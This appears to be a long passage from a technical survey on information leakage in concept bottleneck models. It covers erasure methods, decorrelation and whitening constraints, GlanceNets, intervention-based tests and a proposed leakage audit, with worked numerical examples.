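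LEACE's guarantee failed on new data when Naowarat and colleagues used the method to remove speaker identity from a speech model's representation. They computed the projection from recordings of 40 people, and a linear probe trained on 40 other people still identified those people far better than guessing. When the projection and the probe used the same recordings, the probe did no better than guessing. Computing the projection from 1,172 speakers helped only a little unless it also removed many more dimensions, which began to damage information about the spoken sounds.

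The gap that Elazar and Goldberg found between adversaries and fresh classifiers has, if anything, grown. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six adversarial methods that hide gender in motion-sensor recordings. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is the accuracy without protection, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0% and 18%, while fresh classifiers scored between 56% and 66%. Chen and colleagues explain the gap by noting that an adversary, like any probe, gives only a lower bound on the remaining information.

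Whether removal appears to succeed also depends on the type of probe. *FairSplit* (2026) divides an image embedding into a "fair" part and a part that holds a sensitive attribute. It reports that linear probes recovered the attribute from the fair part only 50% to 64% of the time on one set of features, but a small neural network recovered it in every setting. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that non-linear probes still scored 12 to 14 points above guessing on fine-tuned text models after the best earlier methods.

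Some newer methods do much better. Akbari and colleagues minimise a statistic that is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, and their strongest probes did no better than guessing. With a finite sample, this statistic relies on the dependence being smooth, so it could miss a very small difference between concept scores, much as the f-CBM loss did with a wide bandwidth.

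*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows why one type of probe is not enough, even for testing a method that works well. After the method removed race from one set of tweets, a four-layer network recovered it 52.9% of the time and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing. On another set, the nearest-neighbour classifier was the weakest of the three probes.

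Gradient reversal has also worked well in at least one recent test. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the AUC of a fresh probe made of boosted decision trees fell to 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, when the adversary had a high weight, but the test used only that family of probe. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a more typical result, in which a stronger adversary usually made attributes harder to recover but did not remove them.

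Removal therefore works better in late 2026 than it did in 2018, but the adversary's own score is still poor evidence that the information is gone. Methods that measure dependence directly can bring the accuracy of several kinds of probe near chance. Most of these successes involve attributes such as race or gender, which a model can lose without failing at its task.

### What changes when the hidden information is the answer

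Guessing is the wrong baseline for a fresh classifier's accuracy on a concept layer, because the leaked information is about the species, which the scores should still partly reveal. In the four-bird example, even a pure "black wings" score identifies the species 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a test against guessing would reject it.

Elazar and Goldberg had a similar problem when race correlated with sentiment. They trained and tested their probes on balanced tweets, so that predicting sentiment would not help predict race. For a concept layer, the equivalent is to compare birds with the same concept labels, such as crows and ravens. With 112 labels, there may be few photographs for each combination, so giving the probe the labels as an input is more practical. Makonnen and colleagues do this in their two-probe estimate of I(Y;Ĉ|C).

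Removal is probably also harder for concept layers. Race did not directly help detect mentions on balanced data, yet the encoder still kept some information about it. Leaked information about the species directly lowers the task loss, so training pushes the encoder to keep it in forms that the adversary cannot detect.

### An audit for a concept layer

These results suggest the following procedure for testing a penalised CBM:

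1. Freeze the encoder and record exactly what the label predictor receives for each photograph. This includes any vectors and any noise.
2. Take photographs that the encoder did not train on and divide them into three sets, for training the probes, choosing between them and testing them. If possible, add a test set from another source.
3. Train several families of probe, such as logistic regression, boosted trees, a small neural network and nearest neighbours, to predict Y from C alone. Then train them again on C and Ĉ together.
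4. For each of the two inputs, pick the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the second set. The estimated leak is the difference between their cross-entropies on the test set.
5. Repeat this for encoders trained with different penalty weights, including zero, and with several random starts for each weight.
6. Repeat it with every score rounded to 0 or 1.

The best family may differ between the two inputs, and the labels-only probe needs as much tuning as the full probe. Choosing on a separate set matters because the best of many noisy test-set results will look better than it is.

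The labels-only probe also shows how much leaked information the audit could detect. If the probe already predicts the species almost perfectly, as it should on the standard bird data, the audit has to predict something else, such as the background, or use a model trained on fewer concepts.

Two controls help show how far to trust the estimate. The first is to shuffle the scores among photographs with identical concept labels and train the full probe again. The true leak is then zero, so any other result is estimation error. The second is to add a small leak of known size, for example by shifting all 112 scores slightly up for one species and down for another, and check that the probes detect it. The smallest leak the audit can detect also depends on the size of the test set. If the difference in loss between the two probes has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits across photographs, 2,000 independent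 test photographs give a standard error of 0.011 bits, and the audit cannot reliably detect a leak much below 0.02 bits.

The sweep over penalty weights helps to distinguish a leak that has shrunk from one that has moved:

| As the penalty weight rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The penalty's own measure falls, but the audit's estimate does not | The encoder has put the leak where the penalty does not register it |
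| Both fall and concept accuracy holds | The leak has shrunk, as far as these probes can tell |
| Both fall and so does concept accuracy | The penalty is also removing the concepts |
| The audit's estimate rises | The penalty has made training worse, as in two of Song and Shmatikov's data sets |

Any leak that survives rounding must come from the encoder's mistakes, not from the scores' extra precision. Rounding can only discard information, so if the estimated leak is clearly higher for the rounded scores than for the soft ones, the probe on the soft scores has missed part of the leak.

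Even a careful audit gives only a lower bound on the leak. For an encoder with Gaussian noise, such as that of Almudévar and colleagues, the summed penalty on the same test photographs gives an upper bound.

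## Forcing concept scores apart: decorrelation, orthogonality and latent-variable constraints

The penalties discussed so far limit what the scores reveal about the photograph or the species. Other constraints act on how the scores relate to each other. If the scores for black wings and for a strong beak share no information, neither should contain the other's concept. Researchers call this property disentanglement.

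*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) defines disentanglement in terms of the factors that produce an image, such as an object's shape and colour. A score is disentangled if fixing its own factor also fixes the score, however the other factors vary. Training constraints usually replace this definition with a condition that is easier to compute, such as zero correlation between scores.

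*Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, defines a different requirement, called purity. A concept score is pure if it predicts the other concepts as well as its own true label would, and no better. If black wings and black tails usually occur together, a pure wing score also helps predict black tails, so pure scores for the two concepts are not independent.

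### Independent scores that still leak

Independent scores can also leak. Suppose sixteen equally common species each have a different combination of four features: black wings, a strong beak, a long tail and a crest. Only the first two are concepts. For species with black wings, the encoder sets the wing score to 0.99 if the tail is long and 0.97 if it is short. For other species, it sets the score to 0.03 if the tail is long and 0.01 if it is short. The beak score encodes the crest in the same way.

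The four features are independent, so the two scores are too. Neither score helps predict the other's concept, so ICL and OIS are both zero. But the concept labels only narrow the species down to four possibilities, while the scores identify it exactly, so the scores leak 2 bits. No constraint between the two scores can reduce this leak, because they are already independent.

Debole and colleagues found a real case that resembles this one. They measured disentanglement with a score called DCI, which starts from a model, such as a random forest, that predicts the true concepts from the concept scores. If Pᵢⱼ is concept j's share of score i's total importance in that model, then for k concepts

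Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ

Dᵢ is 1 if score i matters for only one concept, and 0 if it matters equally for all concepts. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, their ordinary CBM had a disentanglement of 0.99 but a LEAK score of 0.18. They note that scores cannot leak if they are both disentangled and independent of everything outside the concept set. The scores in the sixteen-species example meet only the first condition, because they also depend on the tail and the crest.

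The size of the concept set also affects DCI. A score whose importance is split equally between two concepts has a Dᵢ of 0.5 in a set of four concepts but 0.85 in a set of 112, so heavy mixing can look minor in a model with many concepts.

### Orthogonal concept directions

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) work with concept activation vectors. Each vector points from images without a concept towards images with it in a trained network's feature space. Its dot product with an image's features serves as a concept score. If two concepts often occur together, their vectors tend to point in similar directions.

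To separate them, Erogullari and colleagues add an orthogonality loss:

total loss = direction loss + α·‖VVᵀ − I‖²

Each row of V is one concept's direction, scaled to length 1, so VVᵀ contains the cosine of the angle between every pair of directions. The loss, ‖VVᵀ − I‖², is the sum of the squared entries of VVᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix. Each pair appears twice in VVᵀ, so two directions with a cosine of 0.6 add 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 to the loss, and two at right angles add nothing. A second version of the loss gives chosen pairs a higher weight.

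They tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with 40 annotated attributes, and on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds in which they made particular beaks and tails occur together 70% of the time. After 300 passes over the data, the directions were at or close to right angles. The average AUC for recognising the concepts usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. The change varied by concept, and in one network trained on the faces, AUC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young".

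Erogullari and colleagues varied the penalty weight α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on the faces. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the directions became orthogonal and the AUC was slightly higher than without the penalty. At larger weights, the AUC dropped sharply. As α grows without limit, the penalty dominates the loss, so any set of orthogonal directions minimizes it, whether or not they point towards their concepts.

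The method helps with image editing. Adding the ordinary "necktie" direction to a face in an image generator also added a moustache and glasses, while the orthogonal direction added mostly the necktie. Erogullari and colleagues did not measure leakage, and the editing result is not evidence about it. Their method leaves the network's features unchanged, so the features still contain whatever information they had before. They suggest using the loss during training in future work.

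Orthogonal directions also do not guarantee uncorrelated scores. Suppose one feature tracks beards, another tracks neckties, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 across the photographs. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so the orthogonality loss is zero. But each score equals one of the features, so the scores also have a correlation of 0.8.

### Three constraints on extra units

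An earlier study, *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023), constrained the activations themselves. It used CBMs with up to 64 unlabelled units alongside the concept units. These extra units are meant to supply information the concepts lack, but they can also duplicate the concepts, which lets the label predictor ignore the concept units. The study compared three ways to prevent this.

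The decorrelation loss uses the covariance between concept scores Ĉ and extra units R over a batch of b images:

Cov = (1/b)·ĈᵀR

loss = Σ (Covᵢⱼ)² over all i ≠ j

This formula is a covariance only if the units average zero. As written, it also skips the pairs with i = j, such as the first concept and the first extra unit, although those can duplicate each other too.

Whitening changes the layer instead of the loss. It replaces the list x of all concept scores and extra units with

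x′ = D·Λ^(−1/2)·Dᵀ·(x − μ)

where μ is the average of x, and D and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. The formula rotates the data onto axes along which they are uncorrelated, rescales each axis to a variance of 1 and rotates back. Full whitening leaves no correlation between any two units, including two concept units. Zabounidis and colleagues used an iterative version that can stop early and decorrelate only partly.

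Both methods miss dependence that is not linear. Suppose one unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a second unit is its square:

| First unit, A | Second unit, B = A² | A × B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and A × B both average 0, so the covariance of A and B is zero. The decorrelation loss is then also zero, and whitening only shifts and rescales the two units. But A completely determines B, so their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the full entropy of B.

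The third constraint penalises mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are independent. A small network q learns to predict the extra units r from the concept scores ĉ, and the estimate is

I(Ĉ;R) ≈ average of log q(r|ĉ) for matching pairs − average of log q(r|ĉ) for shuffled pairs

If the concept scores do not help predict the extra units, shuffling makes no difference and the estimate is zero. When q is accurate, the estimate is an upper bound on the mutual information. If q lags behind the encoder, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, and the encoder can lower it without removing the dependence, much as it can with a slow adversary.

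Zabounidis and colleagues tested whether the label predictor relied on the concepts by giving it the concept scores of a different, randomly chosen image. If the extra units contain no copy of the concepts, and the concepts matter for the answer, accuracy should drop sharply. CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes, and its concepts were 20 broader groups of five classes each.

| Constraint | CIFAR-100: normal accuracy | With random concepts | Birds: normal accuracy | With random concepts |
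|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 59% | 79% | 75% |
| Decorrelation loss | 60% | 59% | 79% | 61% |
| Whitening | 60% | 59% | 79% | 60% |
| Mutual information | 60% | 8% | 76% | 19% |

On CIFAR-100, the two linear methods had no benefit by this test, while the mutual-information penalty came close to the ideal, which is the 5% accuracy expected by chance. On the birds, the penalty left some duplication, since accuracy stayed above the 2% of a model with no extra units. The penalty also lowered normal accuracy by three points on the birds and by five on the knee X-rays, from 72% to 67%. Whitening did about as well on the X-rays by this test and lowered normal accuracy by one point, but that model also lost more accuracy when the extra units were random.

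These results concern a side channel next to the concept scores. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the label predictor on true concept labels and let the task gradient reach only the extra units, to keep leakage within the scores out of the experiment. We therefore can't infer from the table how well the same penalties would remove leaked information from the scores.

### Two concepts that occur together

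A constraint that forces concept scores apart assumes the concepts are unrelated. Suppose half of all birds have black wings, half have black tails, and the two labels agree for 90% of birds. If the scores are independent and each is above 0.5 for half of the birds, their rounded values agree for only 50% of birds. So for at least 40% of birds, one of the two scores must be wrong. The encoder can make all these mistakes on tails or divide them between the two concepts.

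This is true of any independent scores, at any precision, because rounding cannot create dependence. Two scores that identify their concepts perfectly must share at least as much information as the labels do, which is 0.53 bits here. A mutual-information penalty between the scores therefore conflicts with the concept loss, and the penalty weight determines which concepts are predicted less accurately.

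Whitening has a stranger effect. It removes only the correlation, which is 0.8 for these two labels, so it need not make any prediction wrong. If the original scores are perfect, with +1 for a feature that is present and −1 for one that is absent, whitening turns the wing score into 1.49 × wings − 0.75 × tail, and changes the tail score in the corresponding way:

| Bird | Share of birds | Whitened wing score | Whitened tail score |
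|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings and tail | 45% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Black wings only | 5% | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| Black tail only | 5% | −2.24 | 2.24 |
| Neither | 45% | −0.75 | −0.75 |

After whitening, the scores have zero correlation, and the sign of each still gives the right concept. But the size of each score now shows whether the wing and tail concepts match, so either score alone reveals both. The two scores were pure before whitening and shared 0.53 bits of information; they now share 1.47 bits. The constraint was meant to separate the concepts but mixed them in each score, and a correlation test would not detect this.

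Real concept sets contain many such pairs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show that the bird attributes most informative about species are strongly correlated, and in CelebA beards usually appear with moustaches. One solution is to penalise only the difference between the scores' covariance and the labels' covariance. This would leave pure scores unpenalised, but it would also miss non-linear mixing and the hidden tail and crest in the sixteen-species example.

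### GlanceNets: rebuild the image, reject the unfamiliar

GlanceNets, the models that Marconato and colleagues designed, take a different route to disentanglement. They build on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few noisy numbers, called latent variables, and then reconstructs the image from them. Some of the latent variables are concept scores. The others hold whatever else the reconstruction needs, and the label predictor does not receive them. In principle, this gives the encoder somewhere harmless to put the background. Written as a loss, the objective is

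reconstruction loss + task loss + β·KL(encoder's distribution ‖ class distribution) + γ·concept loss

The KL term pulls each image's latent variables towards a Gaussian centred on the prototype of the image's class, which is meant to encourage disentanglement. The concept loss ties chosen variables to human annotations.

Marconato and colleagues want concept scores to be aligned, meaning that the scores are disentangled and each one rises or falls steadily with its factor, so that a person can interpret it. On three data sets, with concept annotations for 1% to 100% of the training images, GlanceNets were better aligned than ordinary CBMs in 13 of 15 comparisons, with similar task accuracy.

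However, the KL term does not target leakage about the answer. If the classes are bird species, the encoder can place crows near one prototype and ravens near another with little penalty, because training fits the prototypes along with the encoder. An MCBM penalises this grouping because its targets depend on the concept label and not on the species.

Marconato and colleagues use a separate step to stop leakage, which they treat as a problem of unfamiliar inputs, where a model learns its concepts from one kind of image and is then given another. A GlanceNet therefore rejects an image if its latent variables are too far from every prototype or if the reconstruction is too poor. They set the thresholds so that about 95% of the training images pass.

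In the handwritten-digit test, the encoder learned the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" from images of 4s and 5s alone. A linear classifier then had to tell whether the other digits were odd or even. Rejected images received a random answer. Leakage was twice the difference between the accuracy and 50%, so 28% leakage corresponds to 64% accuracy. The second test used simple shapes from dSprites. The shapes barely moved during training, but the task depended on their position.

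| Model | Leakage on digits | Leakage on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| Full GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

Without rejection, the GlanceNet leaked at least as much as the ordinary CBM. Marconato and colleagues rightly conclude that alignment and disentanglement alone are not enough. But their full model, which includes rejection, doesn't remove the information from the scores either. It rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and answering randomly for that many images would alone cut a leakage of 30% to about 4.5%. A probe trained on the rejected images' scores would presumably still detect the leak.

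Rejection is useful when a model is given images it should not classify. It does not help with images of crows and ravens that resemble the training data. It also would not have helped in Mahinpei and colleagues' original parity experiment, because the training and test images both lacked 4s and 5s and so came from the same distribution.

GlanceNets also inherit the assumption that the true concepts are disentangled. Marconato and colleagues say the models can work when this assumption fails, and cite the digits, where an image cannot be both a 4 and a 5. The same three researchers are more cautious in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), where they call GlanceNets insufficient when the assumption fails and say that such settings need new solutions.

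### Disentanglement as a guide to leakage

If leakage is difficult to measure, a designer might measure disentanglement instead. The comparison by Debole and colleagues gives little reason to trust this substitute across different kinds of model. On the celebrity faces, an ordinary CBM and LaBo, a model that takes its concept scores from an image-text network, had almost the same LEAK (0.41 and 0.42) but very different disentanglement (0.74 and 0.28). On the birds, the most disentangled of the five models also had the highest LEAK, though LEAK, as described earlier, is unreliable on that data set.

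Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether such metrics can detect hidden impurity. They generated five moderately correlated concepts and two sets of concept scores that both predict every concept perfectly. In the pure set, a score is a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 slices about 0.003 wide and used the choice of slice to encode the other four concepts. They report that OIS and NIS detect the impurity, while the usual disentanglement metrics do not.

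Almudévar and colleagues made the comparison on trained models, using URR as their standard for leakage. URR is the share of uncertainty about non-concept factors that the concept scores remove. They computed rank correlations, which measure how closely two measures agree on an ordering, between URR and other measures on five data sets. Disentanglement correlated less strongly with URR than OIS did on most of the data sets, but not on AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 animal species.

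Correlations between concepts may explain the advantage of OIS. It compares the scores with the true labels, so unlike DCI, it does not penalize a natural link such as that between wings and tails. But animal attributes such as hooves and horns presumably also occur together, so if this explanation is right, OIS should have had the advantage on AwA2 too. Neither OIS nor DCI measures non-concept factors directly. Both can track URR only to the extent that an encoder that mixes its concepts also keeps other details of the photograph, which may vary between data sets.

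## Correcting concepts by hand as a test of purity

OIS, URR and similar measures estimate what the concept scores contain. Correcting the scores by hand tests how the label predictor uses them. Someone replaces predicted scores with correct values (an intervention) and checks whether the predicted labels improve. If the model uses only the concepts, corrections should generally help. But overwriting a score also deletes any other information it held, so a model that relied on leaked information may get worse.

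### A correction that deletes a clue

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, which are equally common, using two concepts. "Black wings" is true of both birds, and "heavy bill" is true only of ravens. The wing score leaks the species, because it is 0.99 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Bills are hard to see, so the bill score is only 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no, and it is wrong for one bird in five. The label predictor computes

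points = 200 × (0.98 − wing score) + 10 × (bill score − 0.5)

and answers "raven" if the total is positive. To correct a concept, someone writes 1 for yes or 0 for no.

| Corrected by hand | Points for crows | Points for ravens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 or −1 | 3 or 1 | 100% |
| Wings only | −5 or −3 | −3 or −5 | 50% |
| Bill only | −7 | 7 | 100% |
| Both | −9 | 1 | 100% |

The model had already recognised the black wings, so replacing the wing score with 1 corrects no mistake. It only removes the leaked information and pushes the prediction for every bird towards "crow". Correcting the bill score as well restores perfect accuracy, because the true bill shape identifies the species.

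If people correct the two concepts in random order, average accuracy goes from 100% to 75% and back to 100%. A model with a pure wing score would have to rely on the bill, and its accuracy would go from 80% to 90% to 100%. The leak therefore shows up as a dip in the middle of the curve, which someone comparing only the two ends would miss.

### Intervention curves for the information-bottleneck models

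Galliamov and colleagues ran this kind of test on the bird photographs and the AwA2 animal images. They corrected related concepts in groups, chose the groups at random, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

They report that in models trained with either form of their penalty, accuracy rose steadily with every corrected group. The accuracy of plain, jointly trained soft CBMs dipped partway through the corrections. Hard CBMs started with much lower accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections, but reached high accuracy once most concepts were correct.

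For the soft joint model, they also give the average accuracy over the whole curve, from one corrected group to all of them. The table compares this with the accuracy they report for the same kind of model without corrections.

| Data and model | No corrections | Average over the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, plain | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| Birds, bounded form | 72.7% | 65.6% |
| Birds, estimator form | 72.6% | 64.6% |
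| AwA2, plain | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| AwA2, bounded form | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| AwA2, estimator form | 87.4% | 92.2% |

The AwA2 figures fit the claim of a steady rise, but the bird figures do not, because a curve that only rises cannot have an average below its starting point. Either the bird curves come from runs that started at a much lower accuracy, or corrections also hurt the penalised models. The penalised models still beat the plain one by 10 to 11 points on the birds.

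That advantage depends on good concepts. When Galliamov and colleagues replaced 32 of the 112 bird concepts with random ones, the advantage shrank to between 5 and 7 points, and with 64 replaced, the plain model did slightly better. They suggest using this sensitivity to judge the quality of a concept set. But the measurements are noisy. The bounded form averaged 53.1% with eight random concepts and 60.2% with sixteen, although more random concepts should make the result worse.

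They propose a second score, the average gain in accuracy per corrected group. The intermediate accuracies cancel, so the score equals the last accuracy minus the first, divided by the number of groups. A curve that collapses halfway and recovers therefore gets the same score as one that stays level.

Almudévar and colleagues found that MCBMs, which pull each score towards a fixed target for its concept, responded best to corrections at low and medium penalty weights. On Shapes3D, their model with a low penalty weight still leaked at least 1.7 bits about the answer, so a good response to corrections does not guarantee purity.

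### Leakage scores and lost accuracy

Parisini and colleagues call performance under intervention the only robust indicator of interpretability in a CBM and describe CTL and ICL as highly predictive of it. CTL's correlations with lost accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so it is useful for ranking models but a poor substitute for running the intervention test.

Parisini and colleagues used the intervention test to validate their scores, so the agreement between the two cannot show that the test is sound. They also replaced all the concept scores at once. In the crow and raven example, this would not lower accuracy, even though CTL for the wing score would be at its maximum.

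### Leakage that corrections leave alone

Parisini and colleagues use the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy to explain why they consider leakage dangerous. The model's concepts describe the tissue sample, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not cover. If the score for tumour grade also encodes information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

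Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the danger depends on where the clue is. He divides the representation of each concept into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

- Sufficiency, I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual parts contain everything the photograph reveals about the answer beyond the concept labels.
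- Localisation, I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). The overwritten part adds as much about the answer as the true concept would. Here "−i" means all the concepts except concept i.

In the biopsy example, an extra unit could hold the clue about spread while the tumour-grade unit holds only the grade, so correcting the grade would leave the clue intact. An ordinary CBM has no such residual part, because each concept is a single number, which a correction replaces. The defence therefore does not apply to the leakage that most of the penalties are meant to remove.

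To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-correction loss, which is the task loss after true labels have replaced all the concept scores. The label predictor then sees C and R, and the lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

Training cannot change H(Y|C), so minimising this loss maximises the useful information in the residual. The proof assumes that corrections are already localised. Espinosa Zarlenga only conjectures that training will localise them, arguing that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that reading each concept from where corrections appear is simple.

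His experiments support part of this. With only 22 bird concepts, several leaky models gained no accuracy or lost some when he corrected their concepts, including a model with 500 extra units and a concept embedding model (CEM) trained without simulated corrections. With all 112 concepts, every leaky model improved under correction, though some only slightly. Adding the full-correction loss made the models with residual parts respond well to correction even with 22 concepts.

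The result was different for ordinary CBMs on a version of AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts. Before any correction, joint CBMs trained with the new loss were more accurate than independently trained ones. But correcting concepts lowered their accuracy, as one would expect if the corrections removed the leaked information.

### Harm on the way to a full correction

People rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, therefore examined what happens when someone corrects only a few. The group includes both Espinosa Zarlenga and Banerji, who worked with Parisini on CTL and ICL. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

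harm(S) = average task loss after correcting S − average task loss with no corrections

Endpoint harm is the harm measured after correcting all the concepts, and partial harm is the harm measured after correcting only some of them. In the crow and raven example, correcting only the wings causes partial harm.

They prove that sufficiency and localisation do not prevent harm. In their construction, a concept C and a hidden factor U are independent coin flips with values 0 or 1. In one numerical example, the label is Y = C + 3U, and the concept score Ĉ is wrong 5% of the time. An extra unit Z is 0 if Ĉ and U match and 1 if they differ, so the label predictor can recover U by comparing Z with Ĉ.

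Suppose C is 1, U is 0 and the score is wrongly 0. Then Z is 0, and the model recovers U correctly but outputs 0 instead of 1. If someone corrects the score to 1, Z doesn't change, so the model computes U as 1 and outputs 4. The correction increases the error from 1 to 3. Over all cases, the average squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.45.

Localisation holds exactly here, but sufficiency falls short by 0.29 bits. This gap shrinks towards zero as the concept score makes fewer mistakes. Reading Z required the wrong score, so correcting the score made Z unreadable.

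Verghese and colleagues conclude that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when both conditions nearly hold. This is true of the squared error, but only if the 3 in the formula is replaced with a larger number, which also spreads out the possible answers. As a fraction of the answers' variance, the added error is always less than four times the concept score's error rate, or 20% here. The share of wrong answers stays at 5% after the correction. The proof shows that the definition of benign leakage is incomplete, but the harm to a model with very accurate concepts is more limited than "arbitrarily large" suggests.

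They then looked for partial harm in trained models:

- In artificial data with five labelled concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones, they tested all 32 possible sets of corrections and all 120 orders. Without any loss that simulates corrections, 84% of the orders included a harmful step.
- On the birds, they used 80 different sets of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. The models had 32 extra units.

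On the bird data, the full-correction loss reduced endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting every concept now helped slightly. But 91.2% of correction orders still passed through a state worse than no correction.

The 91.2% counts any increase in loss above 0.00000001, so it makes the harm sound worse than it is. The largest partial harm averaged 0.0054 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right species by about 0.5%. However, these are averages over the test photographs, and a correction could harm a single prediction much more.

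To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss. During training, it picks a random set of concepts to correct, corrects one more, and penalises any rise in the task loss:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

Together with the full-correction loss, this reduced the largest partial harm on the birds to 0.0004 nats and the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

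Corrections also did more harm when the 50 concepts revealed less about the species. This agrees with the earlier evidence that incomplete concepts encourage leakage. It also means that corrections are most likely to do harm when a designer has the most reason to allow a residual.

### Does benign leakage spoil the explanation?

Even if corrections work, a leaky model may still not be interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga tried to test this by comparing the linear label predictors of two models with 22 bird concepts. One was an independently trained CBM, and the other had 500 extra units and was trained with the full-correction loss. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two independent CBMs with different random starts. Without the full-correction loss, the overlap was 2.01.

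He argues that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too. The comparison shows that the named concepts play a similar role in the leaky model. But it leaves out the combined effect of 500 units with small weights, which probably account for most of the rise in accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3%. For about a quarter of the photographs, then, the right answer seems to depend on information outside the named concepts.

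Whether a separate residual is a problem depends on what the model is for. A birdwatcher who supplies hints to get a better answer loses little from one. A doctor who needs to know why the model recommends a treatment cannot get the full reason from the concepts, even if every correction helps. The position of Parisini and colleagues is therefore right for the doctor but too strict for the birdwatcher. In both cases, a separate residual is safer than a leak inside a concept score, because the designer can switch the residual off and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

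### Good curves from impure scores

Noise can make a model respond well to corrections without making its scores purer. In the crow and raven example, suppose training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the wing score. The best guess of the species from that score is then right only 58% of the time, so the label predictor learns to rely mainly on the bill, and overwriting the wing score does little damage. But the encoder's averages are still 0.99 and 0.97, so anyone who reads them can identify the species every time. This may explain some of the improvement Galliamov and colleagues found, because their penalised models add noise to the scores and they did not test noise alone.

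The scale of the scores also affects the test. When scores are unbounded, the experimenter has to choose which numbers mean "yes" and "no", and Espinosa Zarlenga uses +5 and −5. If a pure model normally uses +1 and −1, a corrected concept counts five times as much as usual and may outweigh the others, making the model look leaky although it is not. Rescaling the model's scores would fix the curve without changing the information in them. An MCBM has an advantage because its penalty already pulls the scores towards known values.

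In the example, correcting only the wings lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, and 30 of those come from choosing 1 as the corrected value. Writing 0.98 instead would give every bird zero points for its wings. The bill would then determine the prediction, and accuracy would be 80% instead of 50%. The other 20 percentage points, from 100% to 80%, reflect the loss of the clue.

Models can also learn to pass the test. The monotonic loss of Verghese and colleagues sends no gradient to the concept scores, so it directly affects only the extra units and the label predictor. On the bird data, the full-correction loss made corrections work better, but the mean squared error between the uncorrected concept scores and the concept labels rose from 0.141 to 0.156. Adding the monotonic loss lowered the error to 0.146, still above the original value.

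The clearest case comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, who took an ordinary network with no concept loss, assigned 22 of its units to the bird concepts, and overwrote those units with the true labels during training. The trained network improved when he corrected the units. Without correction, the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 80.8%, compared with 93.7% for the model that had 500 extra units and a concept loss. The network had learned to use corrections to a concept such as "black wings", but its own value for that unit was a much less reliable indicator of whether the bird had black wings.

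Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before making any corrections would catch some of the leakage that the curve misses. A correction can fix a mistake and delete a leak at the same time, so the accuracy gained from the fix can hide the accuracy lost with the leak. Rounding deletes only the extra precision. In the crow and raven example, accuracy stays at 100% after full correction but falls to 80% after rounding, because rounding removes the clue without fixing the model's mistakes about the bill. The choice of values also affects accuracy in this test, so the designer should retrain the label predictor on the rounded scores and compare its accuracy with the original.
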